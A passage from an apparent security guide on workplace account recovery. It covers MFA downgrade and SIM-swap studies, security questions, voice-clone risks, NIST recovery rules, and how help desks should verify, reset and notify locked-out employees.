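Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem on 78 services in *Adventures in Recovery Land*. During setup, 28 of the services did not mention that a user might lose the second factor. Login pages usually had a visible link for a forgotten password but often had none for a lost second factor. According to Amft and colleagues, this team also recovered about half of its accounts. Where there is no link, users have to find support themselves, and the outcome may depend on who answers.

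More recent audits have looked at how login and recovery interact. Between August and October 2024, Wang and colleagues examined 50 major websites, wrote their login and reset rules as logical expressions and simplified them. Suppose a login requires a password P and a code sent to mailbox M, and access to the mailbox also lets someone reset the password. An attacker then needs (P or M) and M, which simplifies to M, so access to the mailbox is enough to log in. The researchers found sites where two-factor login gave the same or nearly the same security as a single factor.

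In *Lost & Found*, Rao and Sonkeri (2025) tested automated recovery on 22 popular sites and found at least one weakness on every one. The 15 types of weakness range from recovery that never requires the second factor to a missing activity log, so a stolen mailbox would not necessarily give access to all 22 sites. But several belong on a defender's list. Some sites skipped the second factor when the request came from a device they already trusted. Some left existing sessions open after a recovery, so an intruder who was already logged in could stay logged in. Others accepted a recovery address without verifying it, so a typing error could give a stranger a way in.

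### Downgrade

A downgrade means choosing a weaker login method that a service offers alongside a strong one. A user may choose a text code because their security key is in another room, while an attacker may choose it because the code is easier to steal. Neither has to start account recovery, since the weaker option is often on the login page.

Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021), in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, tested whether people would notice an attacker getting around their security key by asking for a code. FIDO is the family of standards behind security keys and passkeys. In the attack, a fake login page takes the victim's password, pretends to check the security key and then asks for a code from an authenticator app. The attacker ignores the key's response, which would be useless on the real site, and logs in there with the password and code.

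The researchers recruited 51 people in Ottawa and Zürich in late 2019, supposedly to evaluate email software. Each played a new employee at a technology company and received a laptop, a phone, a security key and accounts created for the study. They worked through 15 emails over five simulated days. Four of the emails linked to a fake Google login page, which did not pass credentials on to Google. Afterwards, an interviewer asked participants whether they thought they had visited a fake site.

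| Behaviour | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entered credentials, unaware of phishing | 28 | 55% |
| Entered credentials, but classed as aware | 17 | 33% |
| Entered nothing, unaware of phishing | 1 | 2% |
| Entered nothing, aware of phishing | 5 | 10% |

The often-quoted figure of 55% covers only the first row. By the researchers' generous standard, people counted as aware if they named one phishing email or one genuine sign of phishing, even if they had fallen for the other emails. In all, 45 of the 51 entered their credentials. Some participants found the extra code reassuring because they took it for an additional layer of security.

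The 55% is not a reliable estimate for real workplaces. The participants had no accounts of their own at stake, many were new to security keys, and the researchers had moved some of the messages out of the spam folder by hand. The experiment also had no comparison group without keys, so it cannot show whether, or how much, the keys reduced phishing. It does show that many people will supply a weaker proof after using a strong one. All five participants who avoided the attack relied on ordinary warning signs, such as an odd web address, and not on the key.

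The same team checked the 100 most visited websites and found that 23 supported FIDO. All 23 let users register a weaker alternative, and most required one before a user could add a security key.

Services still offer weaker login methods alongside passkeys, though the count of 23 out of 23 is too old to use as a current rate. CyberInsider's *New downgrade attack threatens security of FIDO passkeys* reports that researchers at Proofpoint, a security company, found a way to push passkey users toward these weaker methods but had not seen criminals use it. Adding a passkey may not remove the older options, so a defender should check each login page for them.

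Ulqinaku and colleagues recommend that an account with a security key accept only alternatives that resist the same attacks, such as a second key. Google's Advanced Protection programme worked this way when they wrote, and required users to register at least two keys. Google warned that restoring access for someone who lost both might take several days. An employer can issue spare keys more easily than a public website can, but some employees will still lose all their keys and call for help. Bicakci and Uzunay (2022), in *Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?*, expect companies that abandon passwords to get "passwordless reset" calls instead of password-reset calls. A help desk that replaces a passkey after a few questions gives attackers another downgrade option.

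### Finding what the list has missed

An employer can look for missing routes by taking the last 50 people in the reset log and tracing how each one regained access. If somebody got back in because an office manager knew whom to message, the list was incomplete. The employer can also ask employees, since people who recovered access without a ticket will not appear in the log.

A second team can also compile a list without seeing the first, and the overlap between the two helps estimate how many routes both missed. Suppose the security team finds 12 routes, the help-desk staff find 10, and six appear on both lists, which makes 16 in all. If the teams searched independently and every route was equally easy to find, the method biologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which suggests that about four are still missing. The true total is probably higher because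 both teams are likely to overlook the same obscure routes, so even a large overlap is only weak evidence that the combined list is nearly complete.

Contractors are easy to miss because their staff may not appear in the employer's directory. Caesars traced its 2023 intrusion to attackers who deceived an outsourced support vendor. An employer should find out who answers the help-desk number at night and on weekends, which accounts that person can reset, and who can reset that person's login. If a contractor runs its own login system, that system's recovery process is also a way into the employer's accounts.

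Dormant accounts need a different check. An employer can compare all working accounts with the current payroll and the list of active contracts, then explain any that match neither. Dormant accounts are risky because a former employee's recovery number may now belong to someone else, and nobody will see a warning sent to an abandoned mailbox.

Emergency accounts let administrators in when the normal login system fails, so they often bypass its rules. Any policy that requires MFA is likely to have a list of exceptions, which is the place to look for these accounts. The graph should include whatever holds the emergency credential, such as a safe or a password manager, and everyone who can open it.

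The list still lacks the people who can reset the accounts of those who do resets. To find them, a defender lists everyone who can reset the clerk's account, then everyone who can reset those people's accounts, and continues until no new names appear. Suppose 12 help-desk agents can reset the clerk's account, three administrators can reset the agents' accounts, and two engineers at a supplier can reset the administrators' accounts. The clerk's account then depends on 17 other people's accounts, although only 12 of them appear in the help-desk procedure. Okta's 2023 warning described intruders who used a single administrator's account to reset others.

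Software can do part of this search. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes attack graphs as standard practice for companies that use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers. The tool BloodHound draws arrows for group membership, administrator rights, full control over another account and open sessions. If it connects an account to the clerk's and the handmade list omits that account, the list has a gap. BloodHound works from permissions and sessions that computers record, so it will not show that a manager can approve a reset by phone unless someone adds that arrow by hand.

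The search should also cover people who can approve their own requests. Amft and colleagues found this on two business websites, which asked the account's owner to authorise a reset. The tester was the only user, so the approval request went to the mailbox the tester had used to ask for help, and the tester approved it. A small company with one administrator may have the same arrangement without knowing it.

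## Deciding what a locked-out person must show

An employer can close some routes into an account, but it has to keep at least one for people who lose their authenticators. A useful proof of identity for them is something the genuine employee still has after the loss and an impostor cannot easily get.

Every proof of identity has two error rates, the share of impostors who pass and the share of genuine people who fail. Both are needed to judge a proof, because a help desk could stop every impostor by refusing everyone, or avoid turning away any genuine person by accepting everyone.

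### Personal questions and staff numbers

The simplest check is to ask for a fact, such as a birthplace or a staff number, and compare the answer with a record. An impostor only has to guess the fact or look it up.

Google's researchers analysed hundreds of millions of secret questions and answers from millions of recovery claims. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) concluded that such questions are generally far less secure than the passwords users choose. According to *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), an attacker with a single guess had a 19.7% chance of naming an English-speaking user's favourite food, usually pizza. With ten guesses, the attacker had a 39% chance of naming a Korean-speaking user's city of birth. These rates assume the attacker knows only the user's language. The groups that phone help desks research their targets first,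 so they should do better.

The questions also shut out many genuine users. Of English-speaking users in the US, 40% could not recall their answers when they needed them. More than 80% of the same users succeeded with a code sent by text, and nearly 75% with one sent by email. Users did worst on the questions that seemed safest. Only 22% recalled their library card number and 9% their frequent flyer number. Answers also change over time, and according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*, the success rate for "favourite food" fell from 74% after a month to 47% after a year.

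Asking two security questions helps less than it seems to. With ten guesses, an attacker had a 6.9% chance of getting the user's city of birth and a 14.6% chance of getting the father's middle name. Bursztein and Caron put the chance of getting both at 1%, but only 59% of users would recall both answers. The 1% figure is the product of the two rates, so it holds only if the answers are independent. An attacker who finds the user's family tree online may get both answers from it.

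A staff number is harder to guess than a favourite food, but colleagues, contractors and anyone who sees a payslip may know it, and employers seldom change it after it leaks. A help desk can use the number to find the right record, but should not treat it as proof that the caller is that employee. Requiring the number also causes trouble, because an employee calling from home may not have it with them.

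### Calls and codes sent to a known number

For a call-back, the agent hangs up and calls a number that the employer recorded earlier. This is safer than trusting the caller ID, which a caller can fake. For a sent code, the service texts or emails a short random number and the person types it in. Either way, the person proves control of a phone number or mailbox. An impostor has to take over that number or mailbox, or get the employer to record a different number before asking for the reset.

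The payroll clerk whose phone is on a train can't receive a call-back or a text, at least until the carrier moves the number to a new SIM card. The help desk could call a landline or desk phone instead if the employer had recorded the number. An employee may also read a texted code out to someone posing as IT.

The best-known test of how well carriers protect phone numbers is *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, by Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton. They opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card. The assistants played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number. They followed a script, and when they did not know an answer, they gave a wrong one or said they had forgotten.

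| Carrier | Numbers moved, out of 10 | What the caller had correctly given |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recently dialled numbers (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing |

The callers succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts. At the three largest carriers, they passed by quoting facts that an outsider could create. For instance, anyone could make a payment on another customer's account and then quote the amount. At the other two, staff sometimes skipped the check, and the computer system still let them complete the change. Some representatives also gave away answers, including one who told the caller whether each guess at a date was getting closer. An employer can prevent this by having agents type in the caller's answer and showing them only whether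 it matches.

The 78% success rate is out of date. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to identify customers. The team also tried one contract account at each of three carriers and found signs of stricter checks, but three accounts are too few to confirm this.

Criminals still hijack phone numbers. In *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025), the British fraud-prevention service Cifas reported nearly 3,000 cases for 2024. Its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reported that cases in the first half of 2026 were up 402% on the same months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) gives the number for that half-year as 4,109. Organisations filed these cases with a shared database, so better reporting may account for part of the rise.

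An employer should not rely on regulation to protect its staff's phone numbers, because the rules may not yet be in force. The FCC (2023), the US telecoms regulator, adopted a rule requiring carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving their numbers. But in July 2024 it waived the compliance deadline for the whole set of rules until a government review was complete, according to tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024).

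Control of a phone number can be enough to take over an account. On 17 of the 145 websites that Lee and colleagues examined, whoever controlled the number could both reset the password and receive the login code. Access to someone's email can also lead to control of their number. Cavaglieri, in *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, describes a Vodafone customer whose email fraudsters broke into first. They used it to reset his Vodafone password and get the code that let them move his number to another network. If a help desk had then texted him one code and emailed him another, the two codes would not have been independent checks, because access to his email had also given the fraudsters his number.

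NIST requires a recovery code sent to a user to have at least six random digits. The code may remain valid for at most ten minutes if sent by text or voice call, 24 hours if sent by email, and 21 days if mailed within the contiguous United States. Ten guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so an attacker does much better by diverting the message than by guessing.

### Saved recovery codes

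A service can also issue a recovery code in advance for the user to print and put away. NIST requires at least 64 random bits, which fit into 16 characters if the service uses only digits and the letters A to F. At a million guesses a second, an attacker would need about 290,000 years to try half of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 64-bit codes, and NIST also requires services to limit the number of guesses. Each code works once, after which the service must issue another.

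An impostor therefore needs the paper, or a photo or file containing the code. That is difficult for a stranger phoning from abroad, but easy for a housemate or someone who already has access to the mailbox where the employee saved a copy. Employees should enter the code on a web page rather than read it to an agent over the phone, because those who are used to reading codes aloud may also read them to a fake agent.

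Lists of saved codes are among the cheapest authenticators to issue, according to NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, guidance written for an earlier edition of its rules. But users have to keep a piece of paper for years and then find it. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that many encrypted storage and messaging services leave users to store a recovery key. They argue that this makes people less likely to turn on encrypted backups.

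A saved code also protects an account only if the service requires it. Amft and colleagues pretended to have lost their backup codes and still got into their accounts on more than half of the sites where they tried this.

### A colleague or manager who vouches

When the clerk has neither phone nor code, the help desk may ask the clerk's manager to confirm who is calling. The impostor then has to deceive the manager, or impersonate the manager to the help desk. But the check shuts out new employees nobody knows well yet, and anyone whose manager is asleep or on holiday.

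A manager who takes a call from "the clerk" will probably identify the caller by voice, which voice cloning has made much less reliable. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The speakers were 100 public figures, and a commercial text-to-speech system made the clones.

| Second recording | Listeners who answered "same person" |
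|---|---|
| The same speaker on another occasion | 69% |
| An AI clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A different speaker of similar accent, age and gender | 26% |

Suppose two in every 1,000 callers are impostors and all of them use voice clones of this quality. If a caller's voice sounds right to the manager, the chance that the caller is an impostor falls only from 0.2% to 0.17%. A manager who went by voice alone would also reject 31% of genuine callers.

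A manager who talks to the clerk every day may do better than these listeners, who did not pick out the speaker's name in 78% of the judgments. Earlier studies that Tang and Groh cite found that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake one speaker for two. That would reduce wrongful rejections, but the manager might still not notice a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified a clone of a familiar professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

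Results also vary widely between studies. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a 2025 test with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners judged the clone and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time. An employer planning its checks should assume that a good clone usually passes, but should not put much trust in either the 59% or the 80% figure.

Training agents to listen for a machine is unlikely to fix this. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, asked 22 people to judge 16 scam-call recordings, half of them human and half AI-generated. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Most participants took five of the eight human recordings for AI. The study is small and used stock voices, not clones of real people, so the exact rate means little. But agents who hang up on anyone who sounds artificial will turn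 away some real employees.

Vouching works better when the help desk doesn't have to trust a voice on the phone. The manager can meet the clerk in person, or call the clerk's home on a number already on file, and then log in with a passkey and approve the request from the manager's own account. An impostor can't approve the request by phoning the help desk as the manager, because the help desk does not accept approvals by phone.

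NIST recognises a version of this called recovery contacts. The account owner names trusted people in advance, the service sends one of them a code, and that person passes it to the owner. NIST allows an extra 24 hours for this and wants services to remind users every year to review their list. Blessing and colleagues consider trusted contacts too cumbersome for everyday logins but worth reconsidering for recovery. The contact can still give the code to the wrong person, so an employer using this method should tell contacts how to check who is asking.

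### Video calls and identity documents

On a video call, an agent compares the caller's face with a photograph on file. An impostor must look enough like the photograph or use a convincing fake. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations can no longer accept a familiar face in a video feed without a further check, but it doesn't measure how often such calls fail. The comparison is also hard because the agent has usually never met the caller, and the photograph may be small and ten years old.

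A colleague who knows the locked-out clerk is better able to confirm their identity than a help-desk agent, because the colleague can ask about something they did together last week. This check is weaker if the attacker has been reading the company's messages, as the FBI and CISA say the Scattered Spider intruders often do. Video calls exclude people whose only working camera was on the phone they lost.

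To prove their identity with a document and a face match, the locked-out person photographs a passport or licence and then their own face, and software or a trained examiner compares the two. The check has to establish three things: that the document is genuine, that its picture shows the person at the camera, and that this person is the employee who owns the account. An impostor who puts their own photograph into a forged passport in the employee's name will pass the face comparison, because the two faces match. Only the check on the document can then expose the fraud, unless the employer also compares the face with a photograph it took when it hired the employee.

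NIST allows account recovery through repeated identity proofing only if the account's owner went through identity proofing before. The service must confirm that the new evidence is consistent with the existing account. If it kept a good copy of the original document or a biometric sample, it may verify the person against that instead of collecting documents again. Keeping these records makes recovery quicker and safer, but it gives the employer sensitive data that someone could steal.

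Suppliers of face matching may quote a single accuracy figure. An employer should instead ask how often the system rejects genuine people, how often it accepts a stranger's ordinary photograph, and how often it accepts a forged document or a fake video. The third measure matters most here, and a system can be poor on it even if it is excellent on the first two. In its August 2026 figures, Cifas reported growing concern about AI-enabled impersonation and digitally manipulated documents.

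People also tend to lose their documents along with their phones. Amft and colleagues told support staff that they had lost a backpack with a phone and wallet inside, and someone in that situation would fail this check. So would an employee who has no passport or has recently changed their name.

### A visit in person

An employee who can reach an office can show a badge or passport to someone at a desk. An impostor would have to bring a stolen or forged document, look enough like the employee, and risk arrest. A criminal in another country can phone a hundred help desks in a week but cannot visit them.

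Fraudsters' habits give some support to this. Cavaglieri reports that they can try to hijack a phone number in a shop or over the phone, but that most now do it online. Convenience may explain this as well as fear of being caught. Lee and colleagues recommended that carriers let customers block account changes requested by telephone, so that anyone wanting to move a number would have to visit a store.

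An identity check done in person is only as reliable as the person doing it, who may be a receptionist with no means of checking a passport. Requiring a visit also shuts out remote and travelling staff, and people who cannot easily travel because of a disability. An employer with several sites can reduce this problem by letting any of them do the check, but it must then train more people.

### A second authenticator registered earlier

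The simplest solution is for employees to register a spare in advance, such as a second security key kept at home. A locked-out employee can then sign in with the spare and doesn't have to prove their identity to the help desk. An impostor would have to steal the key and, on many models, know its PIN.

*Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication* (Kunke, Wiefling and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with 11 other ways of recovering a passwordless login. The others included security questions, backup passwords, one-time codes, the German identity card and several designs that had not been built. The researchers rated each method against 23 criteria for ease of use, ease of deployment and security. The backup key did best, and security questions did much worse than even passwords. The researchers advised against any method based on what a user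 knows, because recovering a passwordless account with a password brings back the weaknesses that removing passwords was supposed to end.

They found one significant drawback to the backup key. The user has to register it separately with every service, and later remove the lost key from every service too. They therefore considered pre-emptive syncing the most promising design. The user pairs the two keys once, and if the first goes missing, the backup authorises a replacement, which each service can verify without having seen the backup before. The drawback matters much less to an employer whose staff reach all their applications through one central login, because each person registers the spare only once.

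The comparison rests on expert judgement, and the researchers tested none of the 12 methods on users. Having nothing to carry and resisting phishing are each one criterion among 23, although an employer would hardly value them equally. Blessing and colleagues note that passwordless FIDO logins ran only on hardware tokens at the time, and they judge that registering several tokens was not viable for the general public. Synced passkeys have since made a second authenticator easier to get. The clerk could use a laptop that can use the same passkey, provided it was not in the bag with the phone.

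### The NIST requirements

NIST recognises four classes of account recovery: saved codes, sent codes, recovery contacts and repeated identity proofing. A service must support at least one. NIST grades logins at three levels of strength, and the proof a service must demand for recovery depends on the highest level the account allows.

| Strongest login the account allows | What recovery must require |
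|---|---|
| Level 1, one factor | One code, whether saved, sent or passed on by a contact |
| Level 2, two factors | Two codes from different classes, or one code and a remaining authenticator, or repeated identity proofing |
| Level 3, phishing-resistant | The same as level 2 |
| Level 3, with the strictest identity proofing | A biometric match with a sample taken at a supervised session on site |

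The words "from different classes" rule out some arrangements that look safe. The clerk's self-service reset in the earlier example relied on two sent codes, so it does not meet level 2. A printed code and a code passed on by the clerk's manager would meet it, and the clerk could use both without a phone.

NIST allows recovery through a help-desk agent only in addition to one of the four recovery classes, and only after the service has analysed the risk and documented the method. A company that offers recovery only through a help-desk agent therefore does not meet the standard, however careful the agent is. The standard does not specify what an agent should ask, so the quality of a help-desk check depends heavily on the risk analysis.

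### Demanding more when a request looks risky

A service can also accept one proof when a request comes from a familiar computer in the usual place, but ask for more when the request looks odd. Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, tested whether five large services do this. They chose services already known to check risk at login, so the results cannot show how common the practice is.

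Researchers tested four Google accounts between October 2021 and March 2022, varying the browser and the internet address. For an account with text-message MFA, someone on a familiar browser who had the phone but no access to the mailbox could register a new email address and receive a reset link there after 48 hours. Google notified the owner during the wait so that the owner could stop the recovery. On an unfamiliar browser, the same person could not recover the account without access to the old mailbox.

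For the other four services, the team logged in to new accounts more than 20 times over about six weeks to establish a normal pattern. They then tried to recover each account twice, once as usual and once through Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. Dropbox and GOG, a games shop, treated both attempts alike. LinkedIn added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, to the Tor attempts. Amazon did so for one account but not consistently.

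The researchers rank these responses by how much they would hinder an attacker who already controls the mailbox. From weakest to strongest, the responses are no extra demand, a CAPTCHA, a question about background knowledge, and an MFA method the owner had set up earlier. A CAPTCHA hardly slows down a person attacking one chosen account. By this ranking, only Google asked for real additional proof. Google's background question asked for an old password, but it was weaker than its rank suggests because recovery continued the same way when the testers skipped it.

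A help desk could copy Google's approach by asking for more proof if it recently refused a request on the same account, or if the caller wants to reset a privileged account. But locked-out people can look suspicious for innocent reasons. Somebody robbed on a business trip will call from a borrowed phone in a foreign city, without their usual devices. The extra demands should therefore include at least one proof that such a person could still give. Callers on a familiar device should still have to give some proof, since an intruder may be using the employee's own laptop.

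### What happens to people who fail the check

Even a good check will reject some genuine staff, and the help desk then has to decide how to handle them. That decision can matter more than the check itself. As an invented example, suppose a help desk gets 1,000 reset requests a month, two of them from impostors, and its check passes 10% of impostors and rejects 3% of genuine staff.

The check turns away about 30 of the 998 genuine callers (998 × 0.03). It lets through an average of 0.2 of the two impostors (2 × 0.10), or about one every five months.

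Thirty colleagues who cannot work will complain, so the help desk lets anyone who fails the check use a manager's word instead. Suppose that passes 20% of impostors. The first check stops 1.8 impostors a month, and 20% of those now get in by the second route:

0.2 + 1.8 × 0.20 = 0.56.

Wrongful resets rise from about 2.4 a year to 6.7. Even a perfect first check would not bring them back to 2.4. Both of the month's impostors would fail it and go to the manager, and 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 a month, or 4.8 a year, would still get through.

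Impostors make up 0.2% of all callers but 5.7% of those the first check rejects (1.8 of roughly 32). A person who reaches the fallback is thus about 28 times as likely to be an impostor as the average caller, so the fallback ought to be stricter than the first check. Help-desk agents are tempted to make it more lenient, because by then the caller is upset and the call has already taken ten minutes.

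| What rejected callers may do | Impostors who get in each month |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.20 |
| Use a manager's word, which passes 20% of impostors | 0.56 |
| Use a manager's word and another proof that passes 10% | 0.24 |
| Visit an office, which passes 1% | 0.22 |

The third row assumes that the two proofs fail independently. If the same story can deceive the manager and get the impostor past the other proof, the true figure could be as high as 0.2 + 1.8 × 0.10 = 0.38.

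The carriers in the Princeton study had the same flaw. In every successful call that involved a check, the caller passed only one after failing the others, and nobody treated the failures as a warning. Cavaglieri's report includes a similar case at the mobile network Lebara. Fraudsters failed its questions in repeated online chats, until an adviser agreed to remove the customer's email address from the account despite another wrong answer. They then spent about £3,500 from two bank accounts and a PayPal account. Lee and colleagues suggest that carriers respond to a failed check by notifying the customer and delaying the change for 24 hours, or by refusing requests for a time. An employer could do the same, though a genuine employee would lose a day's work to the delay.

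### Ordinary and privileged accounts

For most employees, the best first choice is a second authenticator. People put off registering one, so the employer should have them do it on their first day, when they collect their laptop. For those who lose both authenticators, a printed code together with a code sent through a manager is a reasonable second choice. It meets NIST's level 2, works without a phone and forces an impostor to obtain a piece of paper as well as deceive a person. Its weakness is that many employees will have lost the paper by the time they need it.

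Locked-out employees who have no other way to recover their accounts will need the help desk. Its best remote check is probably a call-back to a number recorded well before the request, plus a manager's approval from the manager's own login. An employee whose only recorded number was on the lost phone will have to wait for the carrier to restore it or go to an office. Many employers will find that too strict, but if they drop the call-back, they are relying entirely on the manager. Staff numbers, personal questions and a familiar voice add too little to replace it.

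Privileged accounts justify a stricter rule because an attacker who controls one can get into all the others. Their holders should have at least two security keys, kept in different places, and the help desk should not be able to reset these accounts by phone. If an administrator loses every key, the employer should require them to appear in person and compare them with a photograph or biometric sample it already holds. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 5% chance of impersonating each of four administrators by phone, and so an 18.5% chance of getting at least one account. If requiring a visit cut the chance to 0.1% for each administrator, the overall chance would be about 0.4%.

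There are few such accounts, so the burden is usually tolerable. It may not be if an administrator loses both keys during an outage, 500 kilometres from the nearest office, and is the person the company most needs. Having several administrators in different places, each able to do the urgent work, is better than allowing exceptions by telephone, which an impostor could request by claiming an emergency.

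## Carrying out a reset and reversing a wrongful one

Some impostors will pass the help desk's identity check however good it is, so the help desk should carry out every reset in a way that limits what an impostor can do next and gives the account's real owner a chance to object.

### Who performs the reset

In October 2024, a caller persuaded a manufacturer's help-desk agent to reset the chief financial officer's password, then called back and got a different agent to reset the MFA on the same account. ReliaQuest, the security company that investigated, reports in *Scattered Spider x RansomHub* that the account could not open the company's password vault, so the intruders searched internal files for an account with more access and had the help desk reset that one too. ReliaQuest found that the help desk had broken its own procedures for both accounts.

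Two agents took part in the first takeover, but neither reviewed the other's decision. ReliaQuest recommends technical controls that require a second authorisation before anyone resets a privileged or executive account. If software enforces the rule, an agent can't skip it under pressure, and an intruder who controls one agent's account can't complete a reset alone.

A second person helps only if that person makes a separate check. Suppose 5% of impostors deceive the first agent. If the second agent calls the owner or manager and is equally hard to fool, 0.25% get through (0.05 × 0.05). If the second agent reads the first one's notes and approves 90% of what they recommend, 4.5% get through, almost as many as with one agent. Separate checks take time and need two people on duty at night, so most employers will want them only for privileged accounts.

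An employer can also limit what each agent can do. Microsoft says its "authentication administrators" can add a phone number for MFA, reset a password, make a user register for MFA again, end the user's sessions and delete app passwords. Few agents need all five powers, and removing an agent's power to add phone numbers prevents an attacker from persuading that agent to add the attacker's number.

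Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, recommends that agents check the employee's calendar before acting on any request. If the calendar shows the employee as out of the office, the agent should presume the request is false and refuse it until the employee returns. The check takes very little effort and catches impostors who call while their target is on holiday. It also locks out an employee who loses a phone on a business trip, unless the calendar distinguishes travel from leave.

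### What to remove and what to issue

The help desk can cancel either just the authenticators on the lost phone or every authenticator the account accepts. If it cancels only those on the phone, the clerk's spare key still works. Cancelling all of them is safer if a thief may have taken the whole bag, but the clerk must then register every authenticator again.

Suspending an authenticator is often better than deleting it. NIST lets a service suspend one that may have been compromised, then reactivate it once the owner has logged in with another valid authenticator. A thief can't use a suspended passkey. If the caller was an impostor, the real clerk still has a phone that the service recognises, which helps the service return the account.

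The person then needs a way to log in and register a new authenticator. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) describes help-desk agents reading out a temporary password over the phone, removing the existing MFA method, or both. This is quick, but after the agent removes the second factor, the password alone may be enough to register a new authenticator.

Microsoft's alternative is a Temporary Access Pass, a code that lets its holder sign in without the usual password and MFA. Stanford's pass works once, and Stanford University IT's *Create a Temporary Access Password for Microsoft* tells the user to enter it on Microsoft's security page and set up a new login there. University of Illinois Technology Services' *How to Create a Temporary Access Pass (TAP) in Microsoft Entra ID* (2025) warns users to treat the pass like a password and not send it over insecure channels. If it expires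 unused, they have to ask for another. techbrandon's *TAP issuance*, a practitioner's guide, adds that the user should register a passkey immediately and test it by logging out and back in. An administrator who becomes suspicious can delete an unused pass.

The pass is the better choice because it expires and the agent doesn't have to remove the account's existing authentication methods first. But if the agent reads it out over the phone, an impostor can use it within seconds, so how the help desk delivers it matters more than how long it lasts. Giving it to the clerk's manager, or leaving it at an office for the clerk to collect, takes longer but creates another chance to notice the fraud.

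### Binding the new authenticator

NIST has rules for adding an authenticator on a second device. Suppose the clerk is still logged in on a work laptop and has bought a new phone. The service shows a code on one of the two devices, and the clerk types or scans it on the other. The code must work only once and expire within 10 minutes, and the service may not send it through an insecure channel such as email. The code needs at least 40 random bits if the clerk also enters a username, and 112 if not. An attacker making a thousand guesses a second for the full 10 minutes would have about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of guessing a 40-bit code. Without a username, a guess might match any code the service had outstanding, which probably explains the longer requirement.

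These rules assume that the account owner is already logged in somewhere. A locked-out clerk may not be, but an employer can apply the same limits to a temporary pass. The limits protect well against someone who later finds a code in a notebook or mailbox, but they do little against a live caller, who can use the code immediately. In an attack that CrowdStrike timed, the intruder registered a device 30 seconds after first logging in.

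Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025), which concerns a group that overlaps with Scattered Spider, recommends letting people register a new MFA method only from a trusted network location and on a device that meets the employer's rules. An impostor with a valid pass would then also need something like the clerk's work laptop. Of the measures that take effect after the identity check, this one probably gives the most protection relative to its drawbacks. Employees who lose their laptop and phone together would have to visit an office or wait for a replacement.

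NIST says that after binding a new authenticator, a service should encourage the user to try it straight away. The service must also give clear instructions for undoing a mistaken binding, for example with a button that cancels it.

### Warning the owner

The account owner may be the only person who knows that a reset was wrongful. NIST requires services to notify the owner whenever someone recovers an account or binds an authenticator, and to send the notification independently of the change. Services must support at least two notification addresses per account and notify all of them, though a postal letter is required only in certain cases. The notification must include clear instructions and contact details for an owner who did not ask for the change.

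A warning is useless if it goes to a mailbox the attacker controls, and a wrongful reset often gives the attacker control of the victim's work mailbox. In the attack that CrowdStrike timed, the intruder deleted the email about the new MFA device two minutes after logging in. In other intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike found mail rules that automatically deleted or redirected security warnings. One rule sent a victim's messages to an outside address that probably belonged to the attackers.

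NIST partly allows for this by requiring a service that sends a recovery code to an account's only non-postal address to send a letter to the postal address as well. The letter protects against someone who has taken over the email account, although it may arrive days after the damage is done.

An employer can do better by sending the warning to the employee's manager and to a personal phone or mailbox that can't be accessed with the work login. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) suggests that after a video check, the agent email the manager a picture of the person on camera. The manager can then spot a stranger even if the agent could not. As with call-backs, the phone numbers and email addresses should come from records made before the request.

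The warning is still worth sending to the work mailbox as well if it goes out before the reset takes effect. When the request is false, the real clerk can usually still log in and is reading email as normal.

### Waiting periods and reduced rights

Intruders can act much faster than owners read their messages. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attack in which the intruder became a domain administrator, with control of the company's Windows accounts and computers, less than 40 minutes after first gaining access. At the manufacturer, the intruders had both accounts within an hour of calling and began encrypting systems after just over six hours.

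Suppose owners take 12 hours on average to notice a warning, and that those who have not yet noticed have the same chance of noticing in the next hour, however long they have already taken. The times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of owners who have noticed after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/12).

| Time | What intruders had done by then | Owners who have noticed |
|---|---|---|
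| 4.5 minutes | Exported the company's user list (CrowdStrike) | 0.6% |
| 40 minutes | Become domain administrator (Unit 42) | 5% |
| 6 hours | Begun encryption (ReliaQuest) | 39% |
| 24 hours | Begun encryption in a slower case (CrowdStrike) | 86% |

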